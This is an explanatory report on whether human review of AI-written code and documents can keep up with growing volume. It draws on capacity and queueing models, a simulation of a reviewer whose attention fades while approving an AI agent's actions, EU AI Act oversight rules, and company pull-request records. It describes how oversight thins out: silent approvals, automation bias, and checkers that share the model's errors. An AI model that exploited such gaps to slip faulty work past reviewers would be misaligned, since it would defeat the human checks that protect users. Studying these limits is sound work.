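# Can Human Review Keep Pace with the Output of Language Models?

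## Review as a safeguard and why volume strains it

In a review, a person examines a piece of work before anyone accepts it and can reject it or ask for changes. Software companies review new code before adding it to a product, and scientific journals review papers before publishing them. The practice developed when people wrote the work themselves, and writing usually took longer than checking. Language models, programs that generate text and code from written requests, have changed that. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites company reports in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three leading AI developers, say that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Many organisations still rely on a person to check such output, and how much protection this gives depends on where in the process the person checks it and what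 they can do at that point.

### Where people check

For example, a manager at an online shop might request a small update that lets customers change the delivery address of an order they have already placed. A developer passes the request to an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a command line. The agent searches the existing code, edits several files and runs the shop's tests. It may stop to ask permission for an action such as deleting a file, and the developer's answer is the first human check. This check is often weak. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue.

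When the agent has finished, the developer should read the result and then open a pull request (PR), a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it becomes part of the code. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) describes the next steps in Gerrit, a review tool that was in use well before AI agents. The author invites reviewers, or the system assigns them by expertise. Automatic tools build the program and run its tests. Reviewers comment, the author answers or uploads a revised version, and each reviewer can give a score showing whether they agree with the change and how confident they are. Once the change meets the team's rule, for instance one approving reviewer and one successful test run, the tool merges it, and none of these steps requires anyone to read the code again.

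Suppose the agent's code doesn't check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. Any customer could then redirect anyone's parcel. The page works, and the tests pass because nobody wrote one for this case. An error that causes no visible failure and gets past the available automatic checks is a silent defect. Only the developer or the reviewer can catch it, by reading the code, before it reaches the live shop.

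Documents have fewer automatic checks than code. A hospital researcher might give a language model the tables from a drug trial and ask for a draft paper. The researcher compares the draft with the tables and looks up the references, and the co-authors are supposed to read it. At the journal, an editor decides whether to send the paper out for review. If so, two or three peer reviewers, who are specialists in the field, advise on whether to publish it and what to correct. After the authors revise the paper and the editor accepts it, a copy-editor corrects the language and the journal publishes it. No automatic test along the way catches a sentence that misreports a result. Peer reviewers often see only the manuscript and not the underlying records, so if the researcher misses an error at the start, everyone afterwards may be unable to detect it. A company report or a web page may have no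 reviewer except its author.

### What review is for

The obvious purpose of code review is to find errors. As a formal discipline, it goes back to a 1976 paper by Fagan on inspections at IBM, which prescribed planning, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. Most organisations have since moved to the lighter, tool-based form that Gerrit supports. How many errors review finds is disputed. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites work by Bacchelli and Bird, who found that reviewers' comments mostly concern style, minor improvements and questions about intent, and by Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews at Microsoft seldom catch deep faults of logic. That paper argues that AI agents should take over inspection, so its choice of evidence may favour weak results. But the broader *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) also found that people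 expect review to improve code generally and give them a chance to learn, as well as to find defects.

A reviewer also checks whether the change does what the requester wanted. If a person wrote the code, the reviewer can ask them why a line is there. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), an analysis of practitioners' writing on the subject, describes reviewers who must reconstruct the intent behind AI-written code because no human author formed it. This slightly overstates the problem, since the developer who instructed the agent had an intent and could write it down. The reasons for the hundreds of smaller choices are harder to recover, and doing so takes time.

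Review also spreads understanding. After a proper review, at least two people know how a piece of code works, which helps if it breaks while one of them is away. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists team awareness, shared code ownership and a record of the code's rationale among the benefits. An automatic reviewer could find every error in a pull request and still provide few of these benefits.

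Finally, an approval attaches a name to the work. Mosier and colleagues found in a 1996 experiment, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, that people who felt accountable for a decision put more effort into verifying it. Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approval without comprehension is meaningless. Such approval may still serve to assign blame, which is a reason to distinguish that function from checking the work.

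### Coverage, depth and detection

Three quantities describe how well review works. Review coverage is the share of outputs that receive any review. Depth is how thoroughly the reviewer examines an output, including how long they spend and whether they run the code or think through its effects elsewhere. The detection rate is the share of existing errors that review finds. Coverage is the easiest to measure because review tools log every approval. These include silent approvals, which have no written comment and may or may not follow a careful reading. Measuring the detection rate requires knowing which errors were present, so researchers usually plant them.

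Reviewing a high share of changes, known as high coverage, guarantees little by itself. In version 5.0.0 of Qt, a large open-source software framework, McIntosh and colleagues could link 10,003 of 10,163 changes to a review, or 98%. Developers still had to fix defects in 254 of its 1,339 components in the six months after release. Across four releases of three projects, controlling for the size, complexity and history of each component, the researchers estimated that low coverage was associated with up to two additional defects in a component, and low participation by reviewers with up to five. Coverage had significant explanatory power in only two of the four releases. These are correlations, and rushed work on a component could explain both its defects and its poor review.

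In an experiment reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 participants, most with three or more years of professional experience, to review a code change with two planted security flaws: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an unsafe encryption algorithm. Participants were to assume that the code compiled and passed all its tests, so these were flaws that the tests had not caught. Although everyone reviewed the change, 3% of those who received no further instruction found one flaw and 21% found the other. When the researchers told reviewers to look for security problems, the shares rose to about 46% and 62%. Adding a checklist brought no significant further gain, even when it was tailored to the two flaws.

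A team can review more of its changes and still catch fewer errors. Suppose errors are spread evenly across the changes. If the team reviews every change and finds 21% of the errors, it catches fewer than if it reviews half the changes and finds 62% of the errors in that half, which is 31% of the total.

Peer reviewers of scientific papers do not do much better. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial in which researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into papers sent to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. Training had only a slight effect. Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, points out that some reviewers recommended rejection before they had identified every error, so the count understates their judgement. But the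 reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors, and early rejection cannot explain their low counts.

Neither experiment involved AI-written material or a flood of submissions. Review was missing most planted errors under fairly calm conditions.

### Too difficult, or too much

AI researchers have mostly worried that reviewers will lack the ability to judge a model's output, rather than the time. They study this problem under the name scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems with limited human effort, including systems more capable than their supervisors. For example, a model might produce a scientific argument so advanced that no expert can tell whether it is right, even with more hours to study it. More time would help a developer who has forty ordinary pull requests waiting, could judge any one of them in an hour, and has three hours left in the day.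 The developer's review load (the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs) exceeds the review capacity (the reviewer time available at the required depth).

Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI output exceeds expert understanding. They rely partly on testimony from inside the AI companies. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, writes that he barely looks at raw code any more, and an Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and it is no longer clear what the work has been about. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if staff cannot review code as quickly as its model Claude generates it.

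This is good evidence that people in the most automated workplaces have stopped reading much of the output. It does not show that they could have judged the output if they had read it, and the Anthropic employee's confusion might suggest that they could not. The claim that volume becomes a limit before difficulty does therefore rests mainly on the reasoning that a competent programmer can still follow most software, but there is already too much of it to review. That seems right for ordinary code, but less obviously so in fields where a single output can occupy a specialist for weeks. The two limits also interact, because harder material takes longer to review and so adds to the load well before it becomes too hard to understand. Even for code written by people, *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* found that understanding the change was the main challenge for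 reviewers.

Older definitions of scalable oversight allow for both a shortage of reviewers' time and systems more capable than their reviewers. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote of making effective use of limited human oversight in training, which fits a shortage of time quite well. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues wrote of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. Bodkin and colleagues quote both definitions and say they know of no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of output, and of no documented case of a leading laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. They propose comprehension audits, in which staff explain selected work to an independent auditor without AI assistance.

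### The operator who only watches

More reviewer time would ease the shortage, but reviewers also need practised skills and an up-to-date understanding of the work. Engineers met this problem decades ago in chemical plants and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the human operator still leaves the operator whatever tasks the designer could not automate. The operator mostly watches, and takes over when something has gone wrong and the work is hardest. By then, lack of practice has eroded the operator's manual skill and the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault. Operators also need time to build a sense of the plant's current state, so manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift.

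People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could watch a display effectively for at most about half an hour when little happened on it. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A company also installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Ironically, a more advanced system can make the human contribution more crucial while removing the practice it depends on.

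Unlike a plant operator, a code reviewer can let a PR wait and read it twice. But the vigilance problem probably gets worse as models improve, because a reviewer who finds a fault in one change in three hundred has much less reason to keep looking than one who finds a fault in every third. Bainbridge also concluded that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a rate that the person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. For coding agents, that would mean slowing them to reading speed and losing much of the reason for using them.

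Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, claiming that prolonged use of them weakens the abilities that oversight requires. In randomised experiments in 2026, Shen and Tamkin had developers learn an unfamiliar programming library and found that using AI impaired their conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging. This gives the claim some support, but the experiments tested people acquiring a skill, so they do not show whether experienced reviewers lose one they already have.

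A related weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. Reviewers can show it even when they have plenty of time, but overload makes it worse by pushing them towards shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers who oversee coding agents tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. In the online shop, a reviewer who assumes this will miss the parcel fault.

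### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act names this bias in its article on human oversight, which applies to "high-risk" systems. These are products, or safety components of products, covered by certain EU product-safety laws (Annex I) and systems for sensitive uses such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings (Annex III). An assistant that writes code for an online shop would ordinarily fall outside both groups.

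The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do the overseeing must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
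- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on camera, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find a mismatch in how the Act divides these duties. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and is partly caused by working conditions there. The deployer's own duty, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills and competence. Enforcement is also difficult because proving that an overseer relied too much on the machine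 often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on the number of cases per overseer, although a regulator might argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system whose output they have no time to read.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, citing delays in technical standards among other reasons. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. High-risk systems already in use by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of existing systems intended for use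 by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

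## Mathematical models of review capacity

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the relation between review load and review capacity as an inequality. Reviewers can examine everything properly only if

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that arrive for review in a period, and L is the reviewer time each one needs, so the load is V × L. C is the review capacity in that period. Both L and C are defined for the depth of review the institution requires.

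Suppose a software team receives 40 pull requests a week, each needs an hour of review, and the reviewers have 30 hours between them. They can leave ten pull requests unread or spend 45 minutes on each of the 40. The second choice is harder to notice because the review tool still records an approval for every change. The institution also sets the required depth of review, so it can appear to have enough reviewer time by requiring less thorough reviews.

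Naito wrote the inequality for places such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Anyone may submit to them, mistakes can do serious harm, a person or organisation answers for those mistakes, and no mechanical test can settle whether a submission is right. Nothing there limits submissions to the number reviewers have time to read. A company can tell its own developers to open fewer pull requests, but it may prefer that they open more. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) mentions a company that ordered throughput to be doubled, after which AI review largely replaced human review.

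### When load overtakes capacity

Let the load grow by a fixed percentage g every year. Growth in volume and growth in time per item multiply, so if V rises by 18% and L by 10%, the load rises by about 30%. Let s be the slack, meaning capacity divided by load at the start. If capacity stays fixed, the load catches up after t years, when (1 + g)^t = s. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

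If the workload grows 30% a year, a team with twice the review capacity it needs (s = 2) runs out of spare capacity after 0.693 / 0.262, or about 2.6 years.

Most institutions would hire more reviewers in the meantime. If they add the same number every year, capacity grows linearly and the equation becomes (1 + g)^t = s(1 + at), where a is the yearly addition as a share of the original capacity. This equation has to be solved numerically, but Naito proves that it always has exactly one positive solution. Output that grows by a fixed percentage each year eventually exceeds capacity that grows by a fixed amount. The table applies the formulas to the same team.

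| Change from the starting case | Years until load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 |
| Hire 10% of the original staff every year | 3.9 |
| Double the staff at once | 5.3 |
| Halve load growth to 15% | 5.0 |
| Cut load growth to 5% | 14.2 |
| Capacity compounds at 20% a year | 8.7 |
| Capacity compounds at 30% a year or more | Never |

Doubling the staff does slightly better here than halving the growth rate. But each doubling adds the same 2.6 years and requires twice as many new reviewers as the last, whereas slower growth lengthens the whole remaining period. To last 14.2 years through a single round of hiring, with load still growing at 30%, the team would need about 21 times its original capacity. Naito therefore puts more weight on limiting submissions than on hiring. A binding limit stops V from growing and leaves only the growth in L.

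If capacity also grows at a compound rate h, the crossing time is ln(s) / [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)]. Load then overtakes capacity only if g is larger than h, and the crossing takes a long time when the two rates are close.

Delays begin well before the crossing point because work arrives irregularly. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team as a single queue for human attention. If review times stay the same, the average wait is proportional to ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is load divided by capacity. This factor is 1 when load is 50% of capacity, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. The team in the example reaches 80% after about 1.8 years.

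Waits also lengthen when some tasks take much longer than others. In one of their calculations, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking each draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes and returns as rework, so the average human time per task is 0.85 hours. If one task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 minutes with AI, because a few long repairs delay the tasks behind them. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the manual team is close to overload, so the reduction in average time matters more, and AI cuts the wait from about 5 hours to 3.

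### Errors found and errors missed

Let V be the number of outputs reviewers receive, p the share that contain an error, and d the share of errors reviewers detect. Reviewers find V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). Suppose they receive 1,000 outputs in a month, 2% contain an error, and they detect 60% of the errors. They find 12 of the 20 errors and miss 8. A year later, a better model makes errors half as often, but the number of outputs has tripled and the hurried reviewers detect only 30% of the errors. They now find 9 of the 30 errors and miss 21.

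If output triples from 1,000 to 3,000 while the number of errors found falls from 12 to 9, a manager sees errors found per thousand outputs fall from 12 to 3, which looks like a large improvement. Naito (2026) argues in *The Supervision Paradox* that this apparent improvement removes the usual pressure to correct course. Lawsuits, complaints and new rules follow visible errors, so unseen errors accumulate until one causes public harm and prompts a search for more. Naito presents this as conditional reasoning and does not measure the accumulation.

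With the same numbers, the share of outputs that still contain an error after review falls slightly, from 0.8% to 0.7%, so a person who receives a single output is a little safer. That share may be the right measure for customer-service replies, since three times as many customers got an answer. Naito counts the total number of missed errors instead, because each failure can do severe harm in fields such as drug approval. To keep that total at 8, reviewers would have had to catch 73% of errors.

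Most of the increase in this example comes from the fall in detection. At 60%, reviewers would have missed 12 errors instead of 21. Bartolucci and Vivo show why detection might fall even among careful people. In their model, a reviewer who wants to minimise total cost checks a draft only if its estimated chance of containing an error exceeds

θ / (κ × K)

where θ is the cost of delaying everyone else in the queue, κ is the reviewer's skill at finding errors and K is the loss from an error that escapes. A longer queue raises θ and therefore the threshold. In one of their calculations, a riskier mix of drafts raised it from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewer would pass a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong without checking it.

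Some evidence links review time to quality. Naito cites a study by Frakes and Wasserman of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. The examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. Better AI may also weaken the economic incentive to stay vigilant, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. It is therefore risky to plan review around a detection rate measured when the queue was short.

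### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates the effect of fatigue on a person who approves the actions of an AI agent, such as running a command or deploying code. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score, allows those that score low and refers the rest to the reviewer. The reviewer's reliability r is the chance of catching a dangerous action that the guard has referred. It depends on ℓ, the action's position in the sequence of referrals:

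r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − N))

N is the number of reviews the reviewer can do before tiring, and they catch every dangerous action up to that point. With each further review, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. If N = 25, the reviewer has a 90% chance of catching a dangerous action that comes 30th and a 30% chance if it comes 60th.

Turan applied this to 125 actions and varied the score at which the guard refers an action. Turan had labelled 83 of the actions as needing approval or as too dangerous to run.

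| Reviews before tiring (N) | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that refers too few actions to the human reviewer lets dangerous ones through. If it refers every action, the reviewer tires from checking harmless ones and is more likely to be tired when a dangerous one comes up.

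This result depends on the order of review. If the reviewer could take the riskiest referrals first, adding low-risk ones at the end could only help. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one danger in five, while nobody catches a danger that the guard has allowed. A team can sort a backlog of pull requests by risk, but a person who approves an agent's commands one at a time usually can't, because the agent needs an answer before it continues.

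Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers with rest, whereas the real reviewers in the BMJ trial missed most planted errors in the first paper they read. The set of actions is also small and deliberately difficult, and Turan assigned the labels. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a real team would perform. It is safer to conclude that if people tire quickly and must take referrals as they come, each harmless referral makes them more likely to miss a later dangerous one.

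### What a random sample can catch

Reviewers who cannot read everything can read a random sample. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) consider some form of sampling inevitable, because AI output grows with investment in computing while the number of expert reviewers grows only as fast as people can gain experience. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often errors occur, but it is unreliable for catching a particular error.

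Suppose a company has 10,000 outputs, 2% of them contain an error, and reviewers check 1,000 at random. If they spot every error in the sample, they will find about 20. The standard error of their estimated error rate is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or 0.44 percentage points, so the estimate will usually fall within 0.9 points of the true rate. The total number of outputs barely affects this precision, so 1,000 checks would work about as well for a million outputs.

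Suppose that exactly one of the 10,000 outputs contains a fault that would expose every customer's data. The chance that the sample includes it is 10%. If reviewers detect 60% of the errors in what they read, their chance of catching it is 6%. With a million outputs and a sample of the same size, that chance falls to 0.06%. To have a 95% chance of reading the faulty output, reviewers must read 95% of all outputs. A fault that the model repeats is much easier to find. If it occurs in 30 of the 10,000 outputs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%.

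Missed errors also lower the estimate. If the true error rate is 2%, reviewers who find 60% of errors would report a rate of 1.2%. A company can correct for this by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers find. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends this test to organisations that use AI agents. The correction works only if the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

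AI can make estimation cheaper by scoring many items and leaving selected ones to people. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) simulates such a method for answering a statistical question to a required accuracy. When a human check cost ten times as much as an AI score, the mixed method cost 1,093 units, compared with 1,718 for people alone and 2,021 for AI alone. When a human check cost fifty times as much, the method relied almost entirely on AI, so the saving disappeared.

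### Capping the load

Naito proposes to keep V × L below C by limiting what enters review. Nobody judges a submission's content at this stage, because an AI judge could be wrong and a human judge would use up the time the limit is meant to protect.

The Flow-by-Flow design limits how many submissions each person with a verified identity can make in a period. It also estimates the load of each submission from features a computer can count. For a patent application, these could be the number of claims, the length and the number of references, each divided by the median for past applications. The score is the product of the three ratios, with any ratio below one counted as one. With equal weights, an application at twice the median on all three features has a score of 8.

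Reviewers then work up to a fixed cap, for example 100 hours a week, and carry unfinished work over. People who exceed their allowance or the score threshold can still submit, but they must give up time for each extra submission. In Naito's illustration, they wait at an office that checks their identity, and the wait is two hours multiplied by the ratio of the score to the threshold. A submission with a score eight times the threshold would require a 16-hour wait. A fee would be simpler, but one high enough to restrain a rich company would exclude many other people. Naito uses the waiting room only to show that such a route is possible and hopes someone will find a better one.

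The cap protects reviewers from overload but does not guarantee applicants an answer. If demand keeps compounding, the institution must admit an ever smaller share of submissions to keep the backlog from growing without limit.

Naito compared the design with hiring and training alone in 100,000 simulated cases. Across these cases, volume grew by 10% to 27% a year, and time per item grew by 10% to 40%. The design postponed overload by a median of three years, from year 5 to year 8. In the median case, half of the demand in year 10 still exceeded capacity, compared with 82% under hiring and training alone.

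The gain depends on how long the score works before applicants learn to get around it. If its effect fades within about six years, the design outlasts hiring and training in fewer than half of the cases. Naito had no data to estimate how long the effect would last, because nobody has tried the full design, although the preprint server arXiv and others already limit submissions per person. The simple limit did better, keeping load within capacity for all 30 years in simulations where the time per item did not grow. But this follows from the set-up, because the limit lets volume double at most and every simulated institution starts with at least twice the capacity it needs.

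Naito discusses the design's ethical problems at length. Waiting is hardest on disabled people, those who live far from an office and applicants in poor countries, while a wealthy company can pay employees to wait. Identity checks create personal data. Delay can defeat an urgent court application, and the law entitles people to a hearing within a reasonable time. Naito suggests hardship waivers, faster lanes for urgent cases and a legal filing date secured before the wait begins, so that an inventor does not lose priority.

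Naito's main defence is that an overloaded institution rations attention anyway, through delay and careless review, and that patients or litigants then suffer from the errors it misses. This is a good argument for an open and explicit limit, but a weaker one for the waiting, since quotas or lotteries, which Naito also considers, would ration openly too. Naito does not claim that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks in any particular field.

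A company that controls its own agents can apply a cap without shutting out the public. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the company should slow the agents, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. They would also let automatic rules decide on low-risk, easily reversed actions. The company loses some output, but that commercial loss is much easier to justify than denying someone a court hearing.

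### Could capacity grow as fast as load?

The prediction that review must eventually fail assumes that load keeps compounding faster than capacity. The evidence for such growth is incomplete. Naito cites a study by Kusumegi and colleagues in which scientists who adopted language models produced between 23.7% and 89.3% more preprints, depending on field and background, but those are one-time increases. If load rose by 89% and then levelled off, an institution with twice the capacity it needed would never run out of capacity. For load to keep compounding, more people must keep adopting the models, or the models must keep making submissions easier to produce. Either could continue for years, but neither has to continue at a constant rate.

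Growth in the time per item is even less certain. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code written by people. If reviewer time rose by the same proportion, this one-time increase would make overload arrive about five months sooner at 30% growth. The finding does not show that L rises every year, which most of Naito's simulations assume.

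Whether capacity can compound depends mainly on AI tools. In the earlier paper, Naito treated human capacity as a biological ceiling that tools could not fundamentally change. *Flow-by-Flow* drops this strong premise and allows tools to raise a reviewer's throughput by a limited factor. If a tool cut an hour's review to five minutes without lowering the detection rate, capacity would rise twelvefold, which would postpone overload by 9.5 years at 30% annual growth. However, Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI can relieve an overloaded team only if checking plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand.

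Tools can also examine details that people never had time to check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), some scientists remarked that AI reviewers had read a paper's code, which human reviewers would usually skip. However, Catalini and colleagues warn that review capacity could shrink. People learn to judge work partly by doing routine versions of it, so automating junior jobs may leave fewer experienced reviewers later. Catalini and colleagues suggest simulated practice as a partial replacement for that routine work.

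Review capacity can compound indefinitely only if the human minutes spent on each output keep shrinking towards zero. Eventually, only an AI checker examines most outputs. Naito objects that where a person is accountable, someone must also verify the checker. That is true, but verifying the checker need not take as long as verifying every output. Reviewers can estimate its error rate from a sample of fixed size, however many outputs it handles, so review capacity in this looser sense can grow with computing power.

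The remaining danger is that the checker makes the same mistakes as the model it checks, which Catalini and colleagues call false confidence. If 2% of outputs contain an error and the checker misses one error in ten, errors remain in 0.2% of outputs. If half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, the checker misses all of those, and errors remain in 1.1% of outputs. People carefully reviewing a sample of 1,000 outputs would then find about 11 errors instead of the expected 2, so the company could discover the problem. A sample of that size would almost certainly not reveal a shared mistake that affects one output in a million. AI checking with human sampling could therefore keep pace where errors are tolerable at a known rate and people can repair them. Where a single missed error would be a disaster, a competent person still needs to examine each output, or a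 mechanical check needs to establish that it is correct.

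## Records from companies and code repositories

Software is a good source of real figures on review load and capacity. Tools such as GitHub, a website where many teams keep their code, log every pull request with its size, comments, approvals and the time of each event. These logs measure coverage and delay fairly well but not depth, because an approval without comments looks the same whether or not anyone read the change.

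### A company that ordered a doubling

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for two commercial coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and did not cap spending on them. Few employers offer such favourable conditions, so the researchers treat the gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

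The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests (PRs) a month in early 2025 and 44.3 a month by April 2026. The median PR also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target just by splitting the same work into smaller PRs. The share of PRs that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost zero to about 90%.

He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design to estimate how much of the increase came from AI. Suppose a developer starts using AI in August and goes from 20 PRs a month to 26, while colleagues whose use of AI has not changed go from 20 to 22. Something other than AI, perhaps the new target, probably explains two of the developer's six extra PRs, so the estimated effect of AI is the other four. The design is "staggered" because developers started using AI in different months, which helps separate the effect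 of starting from events that affected the whole company at once.

The method assumes that without AI, the adopters would have followed the same trend as their colleagues. The adopters' output was flat in the months before they started, which supports the assumption. But if a developer began using AI and working longer hours in the same month, the estimated effect of AI could include the effect of the longer hours.

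By this estimate, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. The direction of the increase is more certain than its size. Two stricter versions of the comparison gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers applied the same design to some other measures, including review time and reverts. But they report reviewer load and review coverage only as company-wide trends with no comparison group, so AI may not be the only cause of those changes.

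### How the company absorbed the extra work

By the end of the study, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many developers reviewed them. The average reviewer therefore handled about twice as many, and the typical change was also longer.

The share of pull requests (PRs) that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reviews with a written human comment, which He and colleagues call substantive, fell from about 39% of PRs to about 21%. Silent approvals stayed at about half of PRs.

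Percentages alone are misleading here because the total tripled. The table applies them to a company that starts with 100 PRs.

| Pull requests | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |
| With an automated review | 19 | 260 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The number with a written comment grew by about two thirds, only a little faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

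The simplest explanation is that busy reviewers can approve a change in seconds but don't have the attention to write a useful comment. The log is also consistent with the AI reviewer having already raised the obvious points, which would have left people with less to add.

At the worst point in 2025, one pull request (PR) in ten took more than about 66 hours from its first commit (a saved set of changes) to its merge. This figure fell in early 2026 because fewer PRs received written comments from a human. Among PRs that did, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Late in the study, the company also began to route some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

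Reviewers do not seem to have neglected AI-written code in particular. Among PRs of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to receive a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. These are only correlations, since developers may use AI for different kinds of work.

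### Reverts and other signs of error

Reverts, which are PRs that undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of all PRs, although the company might need more of them if thinner review lets more faulty code through. He and colleagues also checked whether authors had to repair AI-written changes. In the week after merging one, an author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. The difference between these increases is well within chance, so the authors were busier in general rather than especially busy with repairs.

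This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but weak evidence that quality held up. A team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, so silent defects such as the online shop's parcel fault go uncounted until then. Growth in the number of changes also makes the revert rate look better. A revert in April may undo a change from March, when there were fewer changes, but the calculation divides April's reverts by April's larger total.

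A developer whose agent can write a repair in minutes may also prefer fixing a fault to reverting the change. The researchers estimate that bug-fix PRs per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all PRs. They had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a much larger count with a similar weakness, covered 180 million repositories. It found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, although results varied between agents. AI-written commits also came immediately before human bug fixes in the same file less often than their share of all commits would predict. But this test counts only fixes by people, so it misses any fault that an agent both introduced and repaired, and more than half of Claude Code's commits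 contained words associated with bug fixes.

Measures that do not depend on anyone noticing a failure look worse. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) estimated the effect of coding agents on projects that had not used AI coding tools before. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely problems, rose by about 18%, and its score for how hard the code is to follow rose by about 35%. A warning is not necessarily an error, but later changes to code that is harder to follow will probably take longer to review, even if nobody reverts anything.

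### Coverage in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their records, so researchers can check whether the same trends appear elsewhere. Bodkin and colleagues examined 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations involved in AI development. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were widely used, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026.

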